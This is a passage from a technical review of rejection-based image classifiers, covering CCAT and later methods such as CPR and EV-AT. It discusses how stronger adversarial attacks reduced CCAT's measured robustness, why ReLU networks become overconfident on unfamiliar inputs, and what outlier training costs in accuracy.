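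Even an attack that runs for 2,000 steps from the best starting point misses many weaknesses. The final SVHN figures combine seven attack methods with 84 restarts in total. Against CCAT, the best single run reached 23.6% and the next best 13.7%, but all the runs together reached 39.1%, evidently because they succeeded on different images. Against adversarial training, the best single run reached 52.1% and all the runs together reached 56.0%. When the total keeps growing as a tester adds attacks, there is little reason to think that the last attack found every weakness.

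The published table suggests that some attacks were too weak. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.03 moves an image a Euclidean distance of $0.03\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.66$, so the L2 ball of radius 2 contains the whole ball from the first row. The true error for the L2 ball therefore can't be much lower than for the smaller ball. Yet the measured L2 error is 29.0% on SVHN, compared with 39.1% in the first row, and 52.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.4%. The L2 attacks must have missed about a quarter or more of the images they could have broken.

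This weakens some of the comparisons. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that rewards consistent predictions on clean and altered images, had an L2 error of 70.9% on CIFAR-10. CCAT's measured error was 52.2%, but its true error must be at least close to 68%. The TRADES network was also about ten times larger. CCAT may still be much better than plain adversarial training against L2 attacks, but we can't tell by how much from these measurements.

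### A stronger attack in 2023

Chen, who had earlier led the work on ALOE, retrained CCAT with Raghuram and colleagues and attacked it again in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). Their new attack aims at one wrong class at a time, so it can't keep switching between targets, and it tries several step sizes. They also used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning.

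They report robust accuracy, so higher is better. This is the share of test images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly when unaltered, and for which no attack gets a wrong label accepted. They set the acceptance threshold to reject 5% of correctly classified clean images on the colour datasets and 1% on MNIST, so their figures are not directly comparable with the errors above.

| Dataset and radius | CCAT, 2020 PGD attack | CCAT, all 2023 attacks | Adversarial training with rejection |
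|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

Doubling the radius on SVHN hardly affects CCAT under the 2020 attack, as intended. Robust accuracy falls to 9.1% under the new search alone, and AutoAttack lowers it further to 5.5%. So most of CCAT's apparent resistance to larger changes on colour images came from the weakness of the 2020 attack. CCAT also loses its advantage over adversarial training on SVHN.

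The exception is MNIST, where CCAT still resists changes beyond its training radius and adversarial training does not. Chen and colleagues did not test L2 or L1 attacks, so CCAT's best results on colour images have not been tested with the stronger search.

*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which appeared a few months after the correction and used CCAT as its comparison method, still describes CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs.

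### Rejecting images that have hardly changed

Chen and colleagues object even more strongly to the rule that rejections carry no penalty. An attacker may succeed just by causing a false rejection, as with the altered stop sign in the work on ALOE.

They therefore propose a loss that penalizes some rejections. In the simplest version, rejecting an image counts as an error if the change to it is at most a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the radius, and is not penalized if the change is larger. With $\alpha_0$ = 0, a rejection is an error only if the image is unaltered, and CCAT's loss on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 is 0.723. With $\alpha_0$ = 0.05 it is 1.000, the worst possible value, which means the attacker could get every test image either rejected or misclassified. The loss on SVHN is also 1.000. For adversarial training with a confidence threshold, the same increase in $\alpha_0$ raises the CIFAR-10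 loss only from 0.500 to 0.501.

Five percent of 8/255 is 0.4 of a brightness level, which is smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store. For 99.3% of the MNIST test images, CCAT rejected at least one change of at most 0.02.

These rejections follow from the training target. The target for the true class is 63.9% at 5% of ε and 41.4% at 10%. The second figure is well below the threshold of about 0.6 that Stutz and colleagues found on SVHN, so a network that learned its task perfectly would reject images perturbed by 10% of ε. A smaller ρ should reduce the problem, since the target at 10% of ε is still 91% with ρ = 1. The early tests suggest that this would raise robust error by a few percentage points on SVHN and by more on CIFAR-10. But those tests used a single type of attack and didn't count rejections of slightly perturbed images, so they don't show whether the trade-off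 is worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues instead propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which uses an adversarially trained classifier without changing how it is trained. For each test input, CPR runs a PGD search (10 steps within a radius of 0.0055 for colour images) for a perturbation that changes the predicted label. If the label changes, CPR rejects the input.

The idea is to reject inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose every clean image lies at least 0.75ε from the nearest boundary, and the classifier rejects everything within 0.25ε of one. A change of up to 0.5ε leaves the image at least 0.25ε from the boundary, so the classifier still accepts and labels it correctly. A larger change, up to ε, can move the image across the boundary, but by no more than 0.25ε, so the classifier rejects it instead of mislabeling it.

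On CIFAR-10, CPR raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 50.0% to 56.7% at radius 8/255, and from 10.5% to 17.1% at 16/255. On MNIST at radius 0.4, CPR raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 90.4%, compared with 75.5% for CCAT. CPR has to run its search on every input it classifies.

### Is confidence the right score for rejection?

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that CCAT's training adjusts the probability of the true class, but its rejection score is the largest probability, which belongs to a different class when the network is wrong. This objection is only partly fair, because CCAT's target fixes all K probabilities. A network that met this target would have low confidence in every class near the edge of the ball. The objection matters where the network misses its target, which is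 where successful attacks happen.

The probability of the true class, if it were known, would be an excellent score for deciding which predictions to reject. When the network's confidence is above 50%, the true-class probability is above 50% if the prediction is correct and below 50% if it is wrong, because the wrong class then holds more than half of the total. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network was right 53.6% of the time. Rejecting by confidence, with a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions, raised accuracy on the remaining images to 57.2%. Rejecting by the true-class probability would have raised it to 88.8%.

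Nobody knows the true class at test time, so Pang and colleagues train a second output A(x), between 0 and 1, to estimate the true-class probability divided by the confidence. They multiply A(x) by the confidence to get a corrected score. They prove that this score is above 50% for correct predictions and below 50% for wrong ones if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ). For example, if A is off by at most 0.25, this holds whenever the confidence is above 66.7%.

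The guarantee holds only where A is accurate, and an attacker can look for inputs where it is not. When Chen and colleagues attacked the corrected score directly, this method reached 48.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with plain confidence. Pang and colleagues say that their extra output also works with CCAT. Using both would combine CCAT's fading target with a score that estimates the true-class probability.

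The most recent related method gives up the fading target. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), in which the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. The class probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{\sum_{l}(e_l+1)}.$$

With ten classes and no evidence, the prediction is uniform. If there are 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, that class gets a probability of 91%. The values $e_k+1$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Their sum shows how much evidence the prediction is based on.

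During training, EV-AT searches for the change to an image that most distorts the logarithms of these values. The loss penalizes this distortion and includes a term that fits the labels of clean images. EV-AT thus trains the classifier to assign an altered image the same evidence as the original, whereas CCAT trains it to make near-uniform predictions on altered images. At test time, the EV-AT classifier rejects predictions with high entropy, which are those close to uniform.

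Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Besides accuracy, they measured how often a classifier accepts an input and gets it wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. Methods with higher accuracy did not reliably do better on this measure. Compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, IKL-AT raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90%, but it also raised the average rate of accepted errors from 7.85% to 8.00%. In one CIFAR-10 setting, even the strongest of three existing methods had to reject 74% of inputs to keep errors under attack to 5%.

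EV-AT improved both measures, to 71.84% and 6.52%, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for the best earlier compromise, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Much of the gain in accuracy came from clean images. With basic data augmentation, EV-AT correctly classified 88.2% of clean images, compared with 84.9% for that version of TRADES, but slightly fewer attacked images, 55.4% compared with 55.9%.

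The comparison included neither CCAT nor CPR. Its main test was AutoAttack, which searches for any wrong label, but when a classifier can reject low-confidence inputs, an attacker needs a wrong label with high confidence. CCAT lost most of its apparent robustness on SVHN at the larger radius when Chen and colleagues searched harder for confident errors, and EV-AT needs the same kind of test.

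## How far does low confidence reach beyond the training outliers?

Training outliers cover a tiny part of the input space, so a network's predictions almost everywhere else are extrapolations. An unfamiliar input can lie much further from the labelled data than any training outlier, like a sensor reading far outside its usual range. It can also be at an ordinary distance but of a different kind, like a striped test card shown to a network trained to be unsure only about house numbers. The theorem about ReLU networks gives most of the answer for distant inputs. No such theorem covers different kinds of input, and the experimental results for them are mixed.

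### Training can delay overconfidence

The theorem still applies to a ReLU network after low-confidence training. As an input moves outward along almost any ray, the network's confidence approaches 100% unless the largest logit slopes are tied or zero.

A tie between two classes still leaves confidence at 50% or more in the limit. With ten classes, confidence approaches 10% only if all ten slopes are equal and all ten offsets are equal. Training on outliers can bring the slopes close together, but ordinary gradient steps are unlikely to make them exactly equal. Slopes can more easily become zero, because a layer whose units are all off outputs a constant, but the resulting prediction can still be confident.

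With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a logit gap of 6.91. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches 6.91 after 69 units. At 0.001 per unit, it takes 6,907 units. Training that cuts the slope to a hundredth therefore makes the classifier reach 99.9% confidence 100 times further away.

The outliers limit how steep the slope can be, but only under favourable conditions. Suppose they cover a stretch of length R along a ray, the network keeps two-class confidence at or below 55% on that stretch, and the whole stretch lies in the ray's last linear region. The logit gap then stays between −0.2 and 0.2, so its slope is at most about 0.4/R, and confidence can't reach 99.9% for at least another 16.7R. If the outliers cover 20 units, for example, confidence stays below 99.9% for about the next 334. But if one more hidden unit switches on just past the last outlier,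 the slope can change to almost anything, because the penalty was never applied on the part of the ray where that unit is active.

### Scaling noise until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues measured the delay by multiplying each uniform noise image by a growing factor α and recording the smallest α of at least 1 at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. They then projected the scaled images back into the unit cube, which sets every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence. The table gives the median α over 10,000 trials and the share of overconfident predictions after projection.

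| Trained on | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after projection, ordinary training | Overconfident after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The delay varies enormously across datasets. On MNIST, the factor is so large that no real input would reach it. The rough estimate of 9.1/δ for ten classes implies that the largest slope there exceeds the others by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is effectively a tie. ACET multiplied the factor by 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, it left the median unchanged, although Hein and colleagues describe the factor as smaller for ordinary networks in general.

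These inputs are well outside the space of images. A uniform noise image for a colour network lies about 32 units from the origin, and scaling it by 8.1 moves it to about 259 units, while no image is more than 55.4 units away. The projected results are more relevant to an image classifier, but the projected images are unusual. After scaling by 45.3 and projecting, about 98% of the pixel values equal 1, so the image is white with a few coloured specks.

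The comparison between the two projected columns is also uneven, since each network received images scaled by its own factors. CIFAR-100 gives the fairest comparison because the median factors are the same, so the projected images should be similar. On CIFAR-100, ACET cut the share of overconfident predictions from 99.8% to 0.0%, but the same ACET network had 99.9% confidence on the images before projection. It had therefore learned to give low confidence on the nearly white projected images, while doing no better outside the cube than an ordinary network.

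The SVHN result shows that low confidence doesn't cover the whole cube either. The ACET network was overconfident on half of the nearly white images, although its mean confidence on adversarial noise was 10.1%. ACET always stretches the contrast of its training noise to the full range, and changing each pixel value by 0.3 can't turn such an image white. The training balls therefore contained nothing like these images.

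Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of classifier does not have this problem. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the examples, every bump fades to zero, so all logits approach zero and the prediction becomes uniform. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example. For two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all examples, and let S be the largest such total for any pair of classes. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K if

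$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{S}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, γ = 1, S = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability lies between 9% and 11% at distances of 2.64 or more. A ReLU network has no comparable distance, however it is trained. Hein and colleagues described getting the same property in a neural network as an important open problem, and density models such as those in CCU later provided a guarantee of this kind.

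### Do outliers near the data protect everything behind them?

Training outliers can't cover an unbounded space. Lee and colleagues argued that they don't need to, because outliers close to the labelled data are enough. Their evidence came from a network with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained on a problem with two input variables and two classes, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

They first scattered 100 outliers over a square with both coordinates between −50 and 50, avoiding the area of the two classes. The trained network remained overconfident in regions near the labelled data. They then drew 100 outliers from a smaller square, with coordinates between −20 and 20, and the network was confident only around the labelled data and unsure in the rest of the large square. To explain this, they suggested that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution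 space".

But moving the outliers closer also made them denser. The large square has an area of 10,000, so its 100 outliers average one per 100 square units, compared with one per 16 in the small square. Lee and colleagues expected that more outliers in the large square would produce the same good result. Their experiment shows that when there are few outliers, it is better to put them near the data. The plot ends at 50, only two and a half times as far out as the training outliers, so it provides little evidence about greater distances.

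*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav et al., 2019) tested the propagation idea on a similar problem. The two classes were centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and every point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as an outlier. The training outliers were close to the two clusters, but the test points came from the whole square between −50 and 50. The network was highly confident on many points far from the data, so neither confidence nor entropy could separate outliers from in-distribution points.

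Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units and input variables. Replacing the ReLU with the sigmoid, an activation that levels off on both sides, reduced the number of confident outliers but did not eliminate them. The theorem does not cover sigmoid networks, so it can't be the whole explanation. The failures also occurred at moderate distances, well before any limit at infinity.

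The width of the outlier region partly reconciles the two experiments. The small square of Lee and colleagues surrounds the classes with a broad area of outliers, which constrains the network's slopes over a longer distance than outliers close to the clusters do. By the earlier estimate, a band of outliers one unit wide would guarantee protection for only about 17 more units, even if no further hidden unit switched on. The edge of the test square is 40 units from the nearest centre. Under the same assumption, a band 10 units wide would be enough for the whole square.

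When Vernekar and colleagues instead spread the training outliers over the entire square, low-confidence training worked well throughout it. This confirms that coverage solves the problem in two dimensions, but it doesn't help with images. Covering a region 2.5 times as wide at the same density takes 6.25 times as many outliers in two dimensions and more than 10¹²²² times as many in 3,072 dimensions.

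Low confidence spreads beyond the training outliers, but only over a limited distance that depends on how the outliers are arranged. The argument of Lee and colleagues supports putting a limited number of outliers near the data, but not the stronger claim that a thin layer of them keeps confidence low in the space beyond it.

### Does a reject class have to win far away?

Vernekar and colleagues recommend a reject class when the outliers lie close to the data. In their experiment with nearby outliers, a network with such a class labelled the distant test points as outliers. They argue from the theorem that if some class must become certain along each ray, that class should be the reject class, since a detector can then use the certainty.

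Beyond the training outliers, a reject class extrapolates better than low confidence does. Suppose the logit gap between classes A and B is 7 at the edge of cluster A and has to fall to 0 at the outliers two units further out, a drop of 3.5 per unit. If the gap keeps falling at that rate for another two units, it reaches −7, and the network assigns the point to class B with 99.9% confidence. Confidence stays low only if the gap levels off just where the outliers begin. With a reject class, the reject logit rises relative to the others on the way out, and if that trend continues, the network rejects inputs farther out with more confidence.

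This is only a tendency. A reject class can classify every training outlier correctly and still lose further out. Take one input variable x, with class A around x = 0 and outliers around x = 4, and consider these logits for x of at least 0:

$$f_A = 2\max(0, x-6), \qquad f_{\text{reject}} = x - 2.$$

At x = 0, the logit for class A is 2 higher than the logit for the reject class, so A has a probability of 88%. At x = 4, the reject class leads by 2 and has a probability of 88%. The hidden unit in $f_A$ switches on at x = 6, beyond all the training inputs, and from there the logit for A rises twice as fast. The two classes tie at x = 10, and at x = 17 the network gives class A a probability of 99.9%.

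The loss would never correct this, because the hidden unit is off for every training example, so it receives no gradient from the data. Weight decay could shrink its weights, but nothing specifically favours the reject class beyond the training examples. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the classifier will choose the reject class in every unbounded region. Their experiment shows that it can do so in a plane, out to a distance of 50.

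On images, Lee and colleagues found the reject class worse. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with SVHN house numbers as the only outliers, once with a uniform target and once with a reject class. The table shows the share of test outliers that each network rejected at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. (Their text names SVHN as the classification task, but the accuracy and the outlier sets match the CIFAR-10 classifier.)

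| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Uniform target | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, the source of the training outliers | 13.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Scene photographs | 14.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the zeros to overfitting, in which the network learned what house numbers look like and assigned everything else to the ordinary classes. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the outliers in that comparison followed the boundary of the data poorly. They seem to have had generated outliers in mind, but the objection fits house numbers even better, since these differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in one particular way and don't cover the other sides of the boundary. A reject class needs outliers on all sides, and for photographs it is hard to know whether a dataset provides them.

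### Why house numbers do not prepare a network for noise

Low-confidence training with the uniform target also failed to generalize beyond house numbers in the same experiment. It raised the detection of house numbers from 13.7% to 99.8%, but detection of noise was almost unchanged, at 3.3%, and detection of the two sets of photographs fell slightly.

With the roles reversed, transfer was nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and it rejected 99.9% of other CIFAR-10 images and 100.0% of Tiny ImageNet images, scene photographs and Gaussian noise. With ordinary training, the classifier rejected between 46.3% and 56.1% of each. Part of the reason is that CIFAR-10 is more varied than SVHN. The labelled data also matter, because house numbers look alike. To separate them from photographs, a network can learn what house numbers look like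 and treat everything else as unfamiliar. A classifier of animals and vehicles can't easily do the same with its own varied images, but it can learn to recognize the house numbers used as outliers.

The kind of noise probably made things worse. Lee and colleagues drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then cut it off at 0 and 1. About 62% of the values end up at exactly 0 or 1, so the images are extremely grainy. House numbers tend to be smoother than photographs. If the network learned to be unsure about images with too much fine detail, it would stay confident on images with very little. CEDA's results fit this explanation, since its training noise is smooth and it lowered confidence on house numbers.

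Training a classifier for low confidence on one kind of outlier can make it worse at detecting another kind. A second architecture, the older convolutional network AlexNet, gave a clearer example. With ordinary training, its AUROC on Gaussian noise was 49.6%, about the same as guessing. After training with house numbers as outliers, its AUROC fell to 13.5%, which means it was usually more confident on noise than on real photographs.

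These classifiers were weak by later standards, with accuracies between 76% and 81% on CIFAR-10. Even the ordinary 13-layer network had an AUROC of only 10.2% on Gaussian noise, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues reached 94.7% on their own Gaussian noise. The exact failure rates may not hold for better networks, but the asymmetry between the two datasets is too large to dismiss.

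Searching around the noise, as ACET does, extends the transfer only where plain noise already has some effect. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, ACET lowered the SVHN network's mean confidence on classroom photographs to 14.8%, less than half of CEDA's figure, and the MNIST network's mean confidence on clothing images to 23.9%, about two thirds of CEDA's. Neither method changed the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images.

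### From altered photographs to noise

CCAT is a case of transfer in the other direction, from slightly altered training images to noise. Stutz and colleagues tested it on optimized noise images, which they call distal adversarial examples. They started from a uniform noise image and used PGD to raise the network's confidence within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the colour datasets. The table shows the share of these images each network accepted at the threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images.

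| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, half of each batch unaltered | 100.0% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial, whole batch altered | 100.0% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| CCAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT accepted none of the optimized noise. Adversarial training made little difference, although it used perturbations of the same size, so the benefit must come from the uniform targets and not from the adversarial search alone. Stutz and colleagues interpret this as the network extending its uniform prediction from the edge of each perturbation ball to distant parts of the input space. CCAT's prediction also quickly became uniform along the straight line between two test digits, a 2 and a 7, while the adversarially trained network remained confident on the unrecognizable blends.

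Another explanation is that CCAT learns to recognize unnatural pixel patterns. Its target confidence drops steeply after even a tiny change to a photograph, so the network has to respond to very faint disturbances. Uniform noise consists almost entirely of such disturbances. If this explanation is right, CCAT should help less with unfamiliar photographs, which don't contain them. The main tests did not include unfamiliar photographs.

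The attack may also have been too weak to find the confident inputs, since a search that starts from noise probably begins where CCAT's predictions are flat. Chen and colleagues used a stronger search, but they applied it to altered test images, so their results don't resolve this. The radius on colour images was also only a tenth of the radius Hein and colleagues used for adversarial noise. The zeros are good evidence that CCAT has low confidence on noise and very close to it, but weaker evidence about larger regions.

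Similar results are possible without uniform targets. A detector that used an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class, accepted 0.0% of the optimized noise on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

CCAT's low confidence also extended to common image corruptions. Stutz and colleagues tested their networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise corrupted test images, and measured the error rate among the images each network accepted. On corrupted MNIST digits, the rate was 32.8% with ordinary training and 5.7% with CCAT. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 12.3% to 8.5%. This rate excludes rejected images, so part of the improvement may come from CCAT rejecting more of the corrupted ones.

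### Networks that lose confidence without outlier training

Ordinary networks also become less confident on unfamiliar inputs in some cases. Kang and colleagues found that as test inputs became less familiar, a classifier's predictions drifted towards the best constant prediction, the cautious one it would make if it had to ignore the input. For balanced classes, this is the uniform prediction. They measured the drift by the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions and this constant, and judged how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by training a simple model to tell it from the classifier's training data.

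This drift and the overconfidence the theorem describes can occur in the same network. Kang and colleagues analysed ReLU networks without constant terms in their hidden layers and limited the inputs to a length of at most 1. Training tends to concentrate such a network's weights on a few directions, so an unfamiliar input that doesn't line up with them produces small logits. But without constant terms, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. If an unfamiliar input has a logit gap of 0.07, its two-class confidence is 52%. At 100 times the length, the gap is 7 and the confidence is 99.9%.

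Pixel values can't grow without limit, so for images, fading signals may matter more than the theorem, but signals don't always fade. When Kang and colleagues blurred photos of faces, a network that estimated people's ages moved towards its constant prediction. When they instead added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the network moved away from that prediction and estimated higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus happen to contain a feature that the network relies on, which makes the signal grow.

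They also showed how to use this tendency without training outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network predicted the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant predictions favour abstaining. As noise made the images less familiar, the network's predictions approached these constants and it abstained more often. A standard classifier given the same options almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training. The method depends on the signal fading, so it doesn't protect against inputs that make the signal grow, such as adversarial ones.

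### Plain colours, stripes and unfamiliar photographs

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested how larger classifiers respond to simple artificial images. They created 17 tests of 400 images each, including plain colours, stripes, several kinds of noise and shuffled photographs. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. They also published NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, after inspecting each photograph to make sure it showed no object from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

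The table shows the share of images accepted by detectors built on two of the classifiers, neither of which had low-confidence training. One is a vision transformer with additional training on the larger ImageNet-21K, and the other is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Test images | Transformer, confidence | ConvNeXt, confidence | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
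| Black | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain greys | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain colours | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise with every value 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Smooth noise | 0.5% | 0.8% | 27.5% |
| Horizontal stripes | 0.2% | 60.5% | 87.5% |
| NINCO photographs, average over classes | 51.9% | 64.7% | 65.8% |

Overconfidence on noise was a major motivation for CEDA and ACET, but by 2023 these two classifiers showed almost none of it. Both architectures use layer normalization, which bounds the logits, and training sets much larger and more varied than CIFAR-10 probably also helped. The theorem doesn't cover them because neither is a plain ReLU network. But the results are only for unoptimized images, so a search near the noise could still find confident inputs.

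A classifier can pass a test even when its predictions are far from uniform. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, the 95% threshold for a vision transformer and an older ReLU network was a confidence of 38%, while a uniform prediction over 1,000 classes would be 0.1%. The tests check whether artificial images get lower confidence than real ones, which is enough for a detector but not for someone who takes the probabilities literally.

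The striped images show why several tests are necessary. ConvNeXt accepted none of the plain-colour or noise images but most of the striped ones. Additional training on ImageNet-21K reduced that share to 13.5%, which still fails the test. Detectors that use a network's features failed more often. The Mahalanobis distance and two related methods each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, although they are often better on photographs. With the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 27.5% of NINCO photographs, compared with 51.9% for confidence, and it passed the artificial tests. With ConvNeXt, it accepted every black image, which a camera fault could easily produce.

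Low confidence is still harder to achieve on real photographs. The transformer's confidence was above the threshold on all 91 pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often mistake for sea lions, an ImageNet-1K class. A transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes recognized 92% of the pictures as fur seals, so the difference is visible in them. A classifier that wasn't trained to distinguish the two animals is unlikely to have low confidence on fur seals, and training it on noise outliers doesn't help.

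Test sets can also make a classifier look more overconfident than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several common outlier sets for ImageNet-1K and found objects from the known classes in 59.5% of the scene photographs from Places, 25.6% of the Textures images and 41.6% of SSB-hard, a set of classes from ImageNet-21K. A classifier that confidently identifies a zebra in a picture labelled "striped" is right, but the benchmark counts this as a failure. In some cases, removing such images cut the measured false positive rate by more than half. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses SSB-hard and Textures, along with NINCO's checked photographs.

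## What do these methods cost in accuracy and training time?

In the early experiments with noise, filling half of every training batch with outliers mostly did not make the classifier worse at its main task. The larger drawbacks are the computing time needed by methods that search for the worst input, and lower confidence on some inputs the classifier should recognize.

### Test errors on unaltered images

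Hein and colleagues conclude that CEDA and ACET do not impair accuracy. These are their error rates on unaltered test images:

| Trained on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

Gaps this small can arise by chance. On 10,000 test images, two equally good networks that make their mistakes independently would usually differ by no more than 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on MNIST. Only CEDA's result on MNIST, with 74 mistakes instead of 51, is at the edge of that range. These limits are rough because networks tend to share mistakes, which narrows the range, while random starting weights widen it. Hein and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between runs.

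Meinke and Hein repeated the comparison with more accurate networks and found clearer costs:

| Trained on | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | ACET from photographs | ACET from noise | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
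| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |

ACET trained from photographs raises the error by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, which could be chance, and by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, which probably isn't. Trained from noise, it raises the error by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100, both more than chance would usually produce. Outlier exposure lowers the error on CIFAR-10 but raises it by 1.2 points on SVHN. Meinke and Hein trained it with its developers' published code, so some of that difference may come from the training recipe rather than the outliers.

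The GAN method of Lee and colleagues was harder to use with a modern network. Meinke and Hein could not get its error on SVHN below 30% with a residual network, so they used an older architecture, which had an error of 11.7% on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning with outlier exposure has almost no effect on accuracy. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it raised the CIFAR-10 error from 5.16% to 5.27%. The increase was small partly because they chose the penalty's weight λ to keep accuracy nearly unchanged. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error to 4.26%, and Meinke and Hein also found an improvement on CIFAR-10.

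### Is overlap with the data to blame?

Training for low confidence on noise reduces accuracy only slightly. The usual explanation is that noise rarely resembles a labelled image, so giving it a uniform target doesn't conflict with the labels. Outliers close to the data should reduce accuracy more, because the network receives conflicting targets for similar inputs.

In theory, training on outliers can lower a classifier's confidence without reducing its accuracy. In the formula for the ideal prediction, outliers add the same amount to every class, so they never change which class ranks first. Meinke and Hein point out that this holds even if the outliers come from the classification task itself.

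A real network only approximates the ideal prediction, and where in-distribution and outlier data overlap, a smaller error can change the predicted class. The table uses a ten-class problem and an image whose true label probabilities are 80% for one class and 20% for another. It shows how the ideal prediction changes as the weighted outlier density grows relative to the in-distribution density.

| Outlier density relative to the data | First class | Second class | Logit gap |
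|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 45% | 15% | 1.10 |
| 9 | 17% | 11% | 0.44 |

If the network underestimates the gap by 0.5, it still picks the right class in the first two rows but not in the third. Outliers near the data can therefore cost accuracy in practice. (With the maximal log confidence penalty, even the ideal network loses the order of the classes wherever outliers are dense enough, because its prediction there is exactly uniform.)

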